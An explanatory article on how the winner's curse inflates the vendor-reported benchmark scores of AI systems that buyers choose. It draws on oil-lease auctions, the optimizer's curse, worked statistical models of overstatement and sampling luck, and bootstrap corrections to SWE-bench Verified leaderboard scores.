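# The winner's curse in buying AI systems on vendor-reported test scores

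## What is the winner's curse, and why does it reach buyers of AI systems?

The winner's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimate to be worth less than that estimate. Three petroleum engineers named it in 1971, while trying to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights they had won at auction. It happens because an error that raises an option's estimate also makes people more likely to choose that option, so upward errors are more common among chosen options than among options overall. A company that buys an AI system because it has the best published test score makes this kind of choice.

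Many of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 software engineering tasks, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) took a snapshot of its leaderboard, the public ranking of results, when two of the 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%. Vendors also publish benchmark results for their own systems, called reported scores, usually as evidence of quality.

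### Do buyers use the scores?

Benchmarks began as an aid to purchasing. According to *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), standard tests of computer hardware let buyers compare products in an increasingly varied market. Public agencies gave these tests particular weight because they had a duty to compare vendors fairly.

How far AI buyers do the same today is unclear. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but in product and policy work, few treated a high score as sufficient. Low scores were more decisive, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. None of the 19 had a procurement title, so the interviews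 are better evidence about the technical staff who might advise on a purchase than about the people who sign for it.

Usage data weakly suggest that leaderboard rankings influence buyers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched ratings on Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers, to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models. Models within 150 rating points of the leader accounted for 70% of the observed tokens, the fragments of text used to measure usage. But that band is wide, since on the usual Elo scale the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points below it. Good models would also attract both votes and customers even if no customer looked at a ranking.

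The remaining evidence is weaker. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* (PYMNTS) reports that enterprises surveyed by the investment firm Menlo put performance ahead of price, though a firm can judge performance by its own trials as well as by published scores. A commentary in Fortune (2025) warned companies that choosing on leaderboards alone can lead to costly mistakes, which suggests that some companies do this. A cautious reading of the evidence is that published scores help decide which systems buyers shortlist and sometimes which one they choose, which is enough for the winner's curse to operate.

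### Oil leases and jars of coins

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, the engineers who named the curse, worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Their article, *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, was about sealed bids for the right to drill on a tract.

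Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, uses the example of companies bidding for an oil tract. The oil is worth about the same to every company, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company's experts estimate it. Suppose the estimates are right on average, with some far too high and some far too low. Companies with high estimates will tend to bid high, even if every company bids somewhat below its estimate for safety. The winner is therefore likely to be a company whose experts overestimated. It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected. Thaler counts both as the winner's curse. The second outcome is closer to most AI purchases, where the buyer gets a working system that performs worse than its score suggested.

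More rivals make the problem worse. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company might feel fine about outbidding two or three others for a tract, but should feel "ill" if it had outbid fifty.

Their figures show how widely bids could differ. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. Thaler notes that such gaps do not prove that anyone bid irrationally.

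Later studies of oil leases disagree about whether the winning companies lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico dating from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau reanalyzed the same sales using a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and concluded that the companies would have made profits. Even so, they calculated that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that economists have hotly debated whether the curse exists outside the laboratory.

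A classroom experiment removes the doubt, because the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. In an experiment Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which MBA students at Boston University bid on jars of coins or small objects such as paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners overpaid on average, even though the typical student guessed too low, because the highest bid wins.

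### The same effect without an auction

This mechanism doesn't require bids. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The paper gives an example with three options, each truly worth zero. Each option's value is estimated independently, with errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is positive seven times in eight and averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects an average of 0.85 from an option worth zero. A review of any single estimate would find no fault with the method, because the shortfall comes from choosing the highest one.

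The shortfall grows with the number of options. For options of equal worth, *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) puts it at 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.74 with fifteen. If every estimate is also half a standard deviation too high, the shortfall grows by the same amount.

Smith and Winkler called the effect the optimizer's curse. Xu and colleagues apply the older name, the winner's curse, to AI leaderboards, where each score is an average over a limited set of tasks and the top entry may rank first partly because of which tasks were included.

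### Who pays for the error

In an oil auction, a company that bids on an optimistic estimate loses its own money, so it has every reason to check its experts' figures, learn from dry wells and bid lower next time. When a buyer chooses an AI system, the vendor supplies the estimate, and the buyer, who may have made no estimate at all, bears the shortfall. The vendor is best placed to correct a figure that is too high, but it gains a sale by leaving the figure alone. A disappointed customer may later leave, but that penalty is slow where customers rarely switch, and PYMNTS reported that developers who have chosen a model tend to stick to it.

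A second experiment that Thaler describes, by Samuelson and Bazerman, is closer to this position because the seller knows more than the buyer. The buyer makes an offer for a company whose value to its present owners is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owners know the value and accept any offer that meets it. The company would be worth 50% more to the buyer. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 a share on average to its owners, and so $75 to them, and offer something in between. But the owners accept an offer of B only when the company is worth B or less to them. The companies they sell at that price are therefore worth B/2 to them on average and 3B/4 to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the offer on average. Over 90% of the subjects still made a positive offer.

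Practice helped little. When Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll had 69 MBA students play the game 20 times, with money at stake and the true value revealed after each round, only five learned to offer a dollar or less. A company choosing an AI system gets far fewer tries, and it seldom finds out how the systems it turned down would have performed.

### What a reported score contains

A reported score has three parts:

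R = q + b + e

Here R is the reported score, and q is true performance, the average score the delivered system would get on fresh tasks of the kind the benchmark samples. Overstatement, b, is the part of the score that comes from the vendor's choices, deliberate or not, and would not recur in a neutral test of the delivered system. Sampling luck, e, is the part that depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. Luck averages zero before selection, but above zero among systems that buyers select for their high scores.

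True performance in this sense is narrower than usefulness. Several of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed complained of a gap between what public benchmarks test and what their own users do. That gap can hurt a buyer even when b and e are both zero.

Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen system falls short of its reported score, R − q, which equals b + e. A wrong choice means buying a system that is worse than another on offer, and the loss is the difference in q between the best available system and the one bought. A buyer can suffer either without the other. Suppose system A has a true performance of 70, system B has 72, and luck is zero. If both vendors overstate by 3 points, the buyer sees 73 and 75 and takes B, which is the right system but falls 3 points short of its score. If A's vendor overstates by 6 points and B's by 3, the buyer sees 76 and 75 and takes A, which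 falls 6 points short of its score and 2 points short of B's true performance.

System A outranks a better system B when A's overstatement and luck together exceed B's by more than B's true lead. Overstatement that all vendors share equally therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, while vendor-specific overstatement can change the winner. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes the same point about the judges behind a leaderboard, where a bias that raises every model's score by the same amount cannot change which model ranks first. Likewise, an easy set of tasks raises every system's score, and only luck that favors one system over another can reorder them.

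A large disappointment does not prove that anyone exaggerated. In data on 5,610 decisions about transport projects, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed only about 24% of the total cost overrun to systematic bias in the estimates and the rest to selection. The split could be quite different for AI vendors because, unlike road planners, they publish their scores to win customers.

Whether buyers should worry more about disappointment or about choosing the wrong system depends on how far apart the systems really are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier paper, gave figures for three options as the gaps between their true values widen. The unit in the table is the standard deviation of the estimation error. The last column multiplies the chance of a wrong pick by the smallest loss a wrong pick can cause.

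| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option | Average loss from wrong choices, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

When the systems are equally good, the buyer's disappointment is greatest, but the choice doesn't matter. When they differ widely, disappointment and the harm from choosing wrongly are both small. Wrong choices do the most harm in between, where the gaps are wide enough to matter but the errors in the scores are still large enough to hide them. Competition among AI vendors has been narrowing the gaps. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. If the errors have stayed the same size, the best score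 has become a worse guide to what the buyer will get, and choosing wrongly among the closest systems now does less harm.

Many buyers do not take the top score. They set a minimum score and consider every system that meets it, much as Hardy and colleagues' interviewees used low scores to rule models out. This doesn't avoid the problem. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes a systematic overvaluation of any uncertain option that someone chooses because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Suppose a single option is truly worth zero and its estimate has the same standard deviation of one. A buyer who accepts it only if the estimate is above 1 will do so 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimate averages about 1.5, all of it error. A tender that demands at least 80% on some benchmark works the same way. Systems far above 80% would pass with or without luck, so the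 rule inflates their scores very little. The inflation is greatest for systems whose true performance is below 80%, because they can pass only through overstatement or luck.

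## How much does choosing the best reported score favor overstatement?

A high reported score can come from a good system, a vendor that overstates or a lucky set of tasks, and the highest score usually reflects all three. How much each contributes depends on how widely it varies among vendors. The top score mostly reflects quality if vendors differ greatly in true performance and little in overstatement, but if they differ mainly in overstatement, a buyer who takes the top score is mostly picking the vendor that overstated most.

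### Ten vendors

Suppose ten vendors report scores on the same benchmark. True performance (q), overstatement (b) and luck (e) vary across vendors independently of one another, and each follows a normal distribution. Their standard deviations are σ_q = 4 points, σ_b = 4 points and σ_e = 2 points, so about two-thirds of vendors are within 4 points of the average in true performance. The average overstatement, μ_b, is 3 points. These numbers are illustrative, and real markets may look quite different.

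The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of reported scores is

σ_R² = σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e² = 16 + 16 + 4 = 36

and their standard deviation, σ_R, is 6 points. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies, on average, m_n standard deviations above the mean. For ten draws m_10 is 1.54, so the winner reports about 1.54 × 6 = 9.2 points more than the average vendor.

How much of that lead is overstatement? Among vendors in general, each extra point of reported score goes with σ_b²/σ_R² = 16/36 = 0.44 extra points of overstatement on average. This is the slope of a regression line that predicts b from R. The slope equals the covariance of b and R divided by the variance of R, and the covariance is just σ_b², because b is one of the three independent parts that make up R. With normal distributions the line gives the correct average at every score, however high. It therefore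 holds for the winner too, since the buyer picks the winner by looking at reported scores and nothing else. Multiplying the slope by the winner's expected lead, m_n σ_R, gives m_n σ_b²/σ_R. The same steps work for the other two parts:

- The winner's true performance is above the average by m_n σ_q²/σ_R, or 4.1 points.
- Its overstatement is μ_b + m_n σ_b²/σ_R, or 3 + 4.1 = 7.1 points.
- Its luck is m_n σ_e²/σ_R, or 1.0 point.

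The buyer should therefore expect the system to score 8.1 points below its reported score. The average overstatement across all ten vendors accounts for 3 of those points, and choosing the highest reported score adds the other 5.1.

Each part's share of the lead is proportional to its variance, the square of its spread. Luck has half the spread of overstatement in this example, so it accounts for a quarter as many points. Arbuzov derives the same result with all the errors combined into one. The reliability of the scores, λ, is the share of the variance in reported scores that reflects true performance, which is 16/36 or 0.44 here. The winner's score is too high by (1 − λ)σ_R m_n, plus any overstatement that all the vendors share. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, λ is zero and the winner's whole lead is error.

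The scores are still worth using. A buyer who could see true performance directly would gain an average of m_n σ_q, or 6.2 points, over a random choice. Choosing the best reported score gains 4.1 points, two-thirds as much. The buyer loses the other 2.1 points, on average, by sometimes choosing the wrong system. Choosing the second-placed system instead wouldn't help, because under these assumptions expected performance rises by 0.44 points for each additional point reported.

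Animal and plant breeders have long used the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the researchers scored all of them on 600 questions. They picked each round's best version using only 8 to 256 of those questions and measured what share of its lead over the round's average remained on the other questions. The formula, which assumes a bell curve, predicted that share with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites. In the ten-vendor example, an error of 0.064 in the reliability would change the winner's true performance by about 0.6 points. The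 experiment tests only the part of the formula that concerns luck, because the scores didn't come from vendors with something to sell.

### Why average overstatement cancels out

Overstatement shared by all vendors doesn't change the ranking, so its average, μ_b, appears only in the formula for the winner's overstatement. If every vendor raised its score by another 7 points, μ_b would rise from 3 to 10 and the expected shortfall from 8.1 to 15.1, but the buyer would still choose the same system.

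A larger spread in overstatement, σ_b, does lower the winner's true performance. If σ_b doubled to 8 points while the average overstatement stayed at 3, σ_R would rise to 9.2 and the winner's true performance would fall from 4.1 points above average to 2.7. The loss from wrong choices would rise from 2.1 points to 3.5. If every vendor overstated by the same amount, σ_b would be zero, the winner would be 5.5 points above average, and only luck would cause wrong choices. A buyer who wants the best system therefore has more reason to ask how much vendors differ in their overstatement than how much they overstate on average.

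This rule applies only when the buyer compares vendors with one another. If the buyer sets a minimum score, or compares the winner with a system already in use, overstatement shared by all vendors raises the winner's score but not the standard it has to meet. The buyer can then end up buying a system when they should have bought none.

Choosing the best reported score also puts a vendor that doesn't overstate at a disadvantage. Suppose one of the ten reports its score with no overstatement, while the other nine overstate by 3 points on average with the usual spread. If its system is as good as the others on average, it would come first one time in ten if all ten reported in the same way, but here it comes first about one time in sixty.

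The appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French language models, models contamination as a game between developers. Each developer chooses how much test material to include in its training data. Its benefit depends on how far its contamination level exceeds its rivals' average. It loses a fixed amount by contaminating at all, loses more as contamination rises because general ability suffers, and faces an expected penalty for getting caught. Contamination by rivals reduces a developer's net benefit but does not change which level is best for it. So if identical developers all find contamination worthwhile, they will all choose the same level and bear the losses without gaining an advantage. The buyer then sees inflated scores in the right order. But if one developer has less reputation to lose, or thinks it is less likely to be caught, it will contaminate more than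 the rest, and its overstatement will be vendor-specific.

Systems tested on the same tasks also share some of their luck. Xu and colleagues' correction for leaderboards allows for this by letting different models' results on a task be correlated in any way. In Hu and Tang's experiments, candidates in the same round shared roughly 40 to 56% of the variance of their measurement error, because the researchers compared them all with the same existing instruction on the same questions. The shared part cancels, as average overstatement does, so σ_e should measure only the luck that differs between systems.

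### Two vendors

Many purchases come down to two finalists. With two vendors, m_2 is only 0.56, so the expected amounts are smaller. A more natural measure is how often the vendor that overstated more has the higher score.

This happens when the difference between the two reported scores has the same sign as the difference between the two overstatements. The correlation between these differences is σ_b/σ_R, which is 4/6 here. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. (Arbuzov uses the complement of this formula to predict how often two committees would disagree about the same proposals.) The chance that the higher reporter also overstated more is therefore

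1/2 + arcsin(σ_b/σ_R)/π = 73%.

Replacing σ_b with σ_q gives the chance that the vendor with the higher reported score has the better system. This is also 73%, because quality and overstatement have the same spread in the example. The chance that this vendor had better luck is 61%. These outcomes overlap, because the same vendor often has both the better system and the larger overstatement.

The buyer picks the worse system in the remaining 27% of cases. In 93% of those, the winning vendor had overstated more than the losing one. Luck alone rarely reverses the order when it varies half as much as the other two parts. A buyer who discovers that the loser had the better system can therefore be fairly confident that overstatement was the reason. Discovering only that the winner overstated more is little help in judging whether the purchase was a mistake, because most winners overstated more,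 including those with the better system.

### More vendors

The table shows how the winner's lead grows as more vendors compete. All figures are in points relative to the average vendor, so they exclude the 3 points that all vendors share.

| Vendors | Lead in reported score | True performance | Vendor-specific overstatement | Luck | True performance with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
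| 2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

Adding vendors raises the chance of a large error, but it also raises the chance of finding a good system, unlike adding bidders in an oil auction, where the tract is worth about the same to everyone. Going from ten vendors to twenty adds 0.9 points of true performance and 1.1 points of disappointment, and a buyer who cares about performance should accept the extra disappointment. The proportions are the same in every row because m_n multiplies every part. This depends on the assumed bell curves, and it fails badly when a few vendors overstate enormously.

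### A vendor with less dependable scores

So far we have assumed that every vendor's overstatement has the same spread. In practice, one vendor may follow a published procedure closely while another changes its settings from release to release. Both could overstate their scores by the same amount on average, even though the second vendor's scores are much less dependable.

Choosing the highest reported score favors vendors whose scores are less reliable. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. The bidders differ only in how noisy their estimates are, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the time, and the most precise wins 0.85% of the time. A bidder with a perfect estimate would win only if all nine rivals guessed too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions.

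The effect is weaker when systems differ in quality, but it remains. Suppose one of the ten vendors has an overstatement spread of 8 points while the other nine keep theirs at 4. That vendor wins 18% of the time, although its system is no better on average. When it wins, its reported score is about 12.4 points above the average, of which 9.5 are overstatement and 2.4 are true performance. When one of the other nine wins, its true performance is 4.1 points above the average.

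In this case the highest score is no longer always the best choice. Each extra point reported by the erratic vendor raises expected true performance by 16/84 = 0.19 points, compared with 0.44 for the others. A rival reporting 6 points above average would therefore be a slightly better purchase than the erratic vendor reporting 12. But the buyer has to know which vendor is erratic to use this, and can't learn that from a single round of reported scores.

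### When weaker vendors overstate more

Overstatement may also depend on quality. A vendor with a weak system has more to gain from a flattering score and perhaps less reputation to protect. On the other hand, a leading vendor may have more staff to tune its system for the test. Either pattern creates a covariance, c, between q and b. The variance of reported scores becomes σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e² + 2c, and the winner's true performance is above average by

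m_n (σ_q² + c)/σ_R.

The ratio c/σ_q² is the change in overstatement that goes with one more point of true performance. Suppose vendors overstate by an extra half point for every point their systems are worse, so that c = −8. With ten vendors, σ_R falls to 4.5, and the winner's true performance falls from 4.1 points above average to 2.8. Disappointment, excluding the 3 points of overstatement that all vendors share, also falls from 5.1 points to 4.1, because the weak vendors' extra overstatement brings the reported scores closer together. If stronger vendors overstate more instead, with c = 8, the winner's true performance rises to 5.1 points above average and disappointment rises to 6.0 points, again excluding the shared 3. Disappointment is therefore a misleading measure of how well the market works, since it falls when weak vendors exaggerate more, even though buyers then make more wrong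 choices.

The quality gain is zero when c = −σ_q². Overstatement then rises by one point for every point of lost quality, so the reported score carries no information about true performance. In the example, this would require a perfect negative correlation, with every weak vendor's overstatement exactly offsetting its lower quality. A much weaker correlation can be enough when overstatement varies more than quality. If σ_b were 8, the correlation would only need to be −0.5.

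A stronger negative correlation makes the best score a sign of a below-average system. With σ_b = 8 and a correlation of −0.75, c is −24 and the expected winner is 2.1 points worse than the average vendor, whereas in the original example it was 4.1 points better. In both markets, reported scores have a standard deviation of exactly 6 points and the winner's expected lead is 9.2, so a buyer could tell the markets apart only with measurements from outside the vendors.

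Choosing the highest score can also fail when error is uncorrelated with quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Options within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of two, and all other options have no error. A very high score can come from an exceptional option or from a mediocre one with a large error. As the required score rises, mediocre options eventually make up nearly all of those that pass, because their errors spread more widely than quality does. The expected quality of the passing options therefore falls back toward the average.

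### Rare, very large overstatement

A bell curve makes extreme values very rare. With σ_b = 4, only about one vendor in 3.5 million would overstate by at least 20 points more than the average. Yet a vendor that trained its system on the test answers could easily overstate by that much. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common, change the results more than any correction to the averages does.

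Kwa and colleagues studied this problem in the training of language models, where a second model scores the answers and training pushes the first model toward high scores. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error, much like a reported score. They asked what happens to true value when someone keeps only the options that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is lighter than exponential, as a bell curve's is, the expected true value of the remaining options grows without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value returns to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random.

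Suppose system A is truly 5 points better than system B, and the bar is 20 points above B's true performance. B needs an error of 20 points to pass, and A needs 15. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4, an error above 15 is about 300 times as likely as one above 20, so systems like A make up nearly all of those that pass. Now suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. Then A is only 2.4 times as likely to pass as B, and if the bar were 100 points above B's true performance, A would be only 1.2 times as likely. A heavy tail gets flatter further out, so as the bar rises, being the better system makes less difference to the chance of passing.

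El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between score and true value among top scorers. With normal errors, it falls toward zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. In the ten-vendor example, the correlation is 0.67 over all vendors and still about 0.35 among the top tenth by score. When errors have power-law tails, like the 1/x³ above, and true values have a ceiling, the correlation among top scorers can turn negative. A weak option needs a larger error than a strong one to pass the same cutoff, and under a power law the option that needs the larger error also tends to overshoot the cutoff by more, so weak options are overrepresented among the very highest scores. As a rough guide for this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting less than the top 14%, even when score and true value have an overall correlation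 of 0.99. A buyer who takes the best of ten selects the top 10%, which is stricter than that guide advises.

Heavy tails do no harm when true performance has a heavier tail than the error. If a few systems are far ahead of all others and overstatement is usually modest, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results imply that the highest scores are an excellent guide to true performance. This can be more complicated when error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors go with low true value, and finds that selection then drives true value toward zero faster when the error has a lighter tail.

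How far this applies to a purchase is less certain. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so overstatement cannot grow without limit, and no buyer keeps raising the required score forever. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. They found that the scores one widely used scoring model gave to ordinary text were approximately normally distributed, but errors in a scoring model are not the same as vendors' overstatement.

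A small change to the ten-vendor example shows that no infinite tail is necessary. Keep everything as before, but give each vendor a 5% chance of an extra 25 points because test answers leaked into its training data. With ten vendors, there is a 40% chance that at least one has such a leak, and a vendor with a leak almost always wins. The winner's expected true performance then depends on the number of vendors in a new way:

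| Vendors | True performance above average, no leaks | With a 5% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Considering more than about ten vendors makes the buyer worse off, because a larger field is more likely to include a vendor with a leak, whose system is no better than average.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar rise and fall in simulated industries. Each industry had 50 firms, on average half of them skilled at the start, and a firm's performance was its skill plus luck that stayed with it for life. In every period the worst-performing tenth of firms closed and new ones replaced them. With normally distributed luck, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. With heavy-tailed luck, it rose at first and then sank back toward half, because the firms that survived longest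 were those with enormous luck. When firms drew new luck each period, the decline disappeared even with heavy tails. A vendor's overstatement resembles lasting luck if the same leaked answers or favorable settings raise its score each time it runs the test.

The possibility of a leak also affects how a buyer should interpret a single remarkable score. In the leak example, a vendor that reports 12 points above the average of vendors without leaks has only a 4% chance of having a leak, and its expected true performance is 4.9 points above average. At 20 points above, the chance of a leak is 91% and expected true performance is 1.2 points below average, so a buyer in a market like this should prefer the vendor with the lower score.

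## How much of a winning score is sampling luck?

If every vendor tested its system neutrally and published whatever score it got, only luck would inflate the winning score. The amount of inflation depends mainly on how many tasks the test has and how many systems are close to the top.

### The error in a single score

Many benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks a system solves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar tasks. True performance is then the system's pass rate over the whole pool. If that rate is p and the test has N independent tasks, the observed pass rate has a standard deviation, or standard error, of

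√(p(1 − p)/N)

A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), and averaging N independent results divides the variance by N. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| True pass rate | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate. A system that truly solves 80% of tasks could therefore easily score from 76.5% to 83.5% on a test of 500 tasks, or from 69% to 91% on a test of 50.

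The formula covers luck in which tasks the test contains and in whether the system solves a task on the attempt that counts. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance, and randomness in the answers accounts for the rest. Running every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variance from the answers. In this example, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half.

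Real errors are often larger than the formula suggests. Many tests contain groups of related questions, which a system tends to get right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated runs of the same test often vary more than this kind of formula predicts, especially for agents that work through many steps.

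The usual formula for 95% intervals is also less reliable on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 tasks and found that the formula's intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system solves every task, the formula gives an error of zero. Better intervals exist and are easy to compute, but short tests will remain common because expert-written tasks are expensive. MLE-Bench, for example, has 75 tasks, each a machine learning competition.

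An average over several benchmarks can also be less precise than its total number of questions suggests. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined five versions of a small language model on the unweighted average of two tests, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). GSM8K contributed about 91% of the variance of that average, because both tests count equally and the shorter one has a larger sampling error.

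### Can the test tell two systems apart?

When two systems attempt the same tasks, luck that affects both scores cancels out of the difference between them, so the comparison is more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose each system passes 80% of 500 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference between the scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points if their results were unrelated, but 1.8 points if their results on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.5.

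Even then, 500 tasks can confirm only large differences. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they would detect a true 5-point gap 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gap as often would take about 1,400 tasks. Miller's own example requires only 969, because it assumes that the difference between systems varies less from question to question.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and corrected for making 40 comparisons at once. It could not confirm any gap of 2 points or less. It confirmed four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, and 16 of the 17 gaps between 5 and 15 points.

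Yang and Chen tested the gap between each model on that leaderboard and the one ranked just below it. Of the 394 gaps, 391 lacked statistical support, but with 395 models on one scale, adjacent scores are bound to be close. The leader's gap over the runner-up was one of the three exceptions, although its support weakens if the developer privately tried many variants and submitted the best.

A buyer has to choose even when no test can confirm the gap, and the higher score is still the best guess if vendors are honest. With two finalists, the average loss from wrong choices is the true gap multiplied by the chance that luck puts the worse system ahead. As in Smith and Winkler's example, the loss is greatest at a middling gap. Here that gap is about three-quarters of the standard error of the difference, and the loss is only 0.17 standard errors. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the buyer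 would lose at most 0.3 points of true performance on average. On a test of 50 tasks, the maximum average loss is about 1 point.

### Estimating the winner's inflation

Sampling luck can inflate the winner's score by much more than it lowers the true pass rate of the model chosen. Xu and colleagues simulated two models that truly solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks, with independent results on a 500-task test. The winner scored 51.5% on average, 1.2 points above its average true pass rate of 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time, but choosing the winner lowered the true pass rate by an average of only 0.2 points compared with always choosing the better model.

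On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true pass rates. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the data already collected and observes how the results change. They treat the tasks in the test as if they were the entire pool, so each system's score on the full test plays the part of its true performance. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the procedure is:

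1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats. Keep all the systems' results on each task together, so that any luck they share stays shared.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same system's score on all 500. The difference is the winner's excess.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller test involves more luck than the full one.

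Drawing fewer tasks than the test contains corrects for a flaw in the ordinary bootstrap. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one leads by a point through luck. If each draw has 500 tasks, as many as the full test, the leader wins too often, as if its lead were a real advantage, and the estimated excess in the winning score is too small. In smaller draws, luck is larger relative to the one-point lead, so the two systems win more nearly equally often, as they would on fresh tests. In simulations modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 points of that uncorrected, and smaller draws left 0.21.

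### The leaders of SWE-bench Verified

Two systems shared first place at 79.2%. Their estimated inflation is 0.9 points, so their adjusted score is 78.3%. Because the leaders were tied, Xu and colleagues averaged the estimate for first place, 1.12 points, with the estimate for second place.

The inflation is probably less than 3 points. It would be about 3 points if 13 equally good systems had independent luck with a standard error of 1.8 points, but these systems share some of their luck and are probably not all equally good.

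The order at the top is much less certain than the scores make it look. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. To group systems that can't be reliably ranked on the test, Xu and colleagues took the middle 80% of each system's ranks across the draws and put systems in the same tier if those ranges all had at least one rank in common. The top tier held 13 of the 173 systems.

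The number of tied leaders depends on the method. It grows to 29 with 99% of the ranks instead of 80%, and shrinks to four if results on tasks from the same software project are correlated. The estimated inflation barely changes in the correlated case, so it is more dependable than the count.

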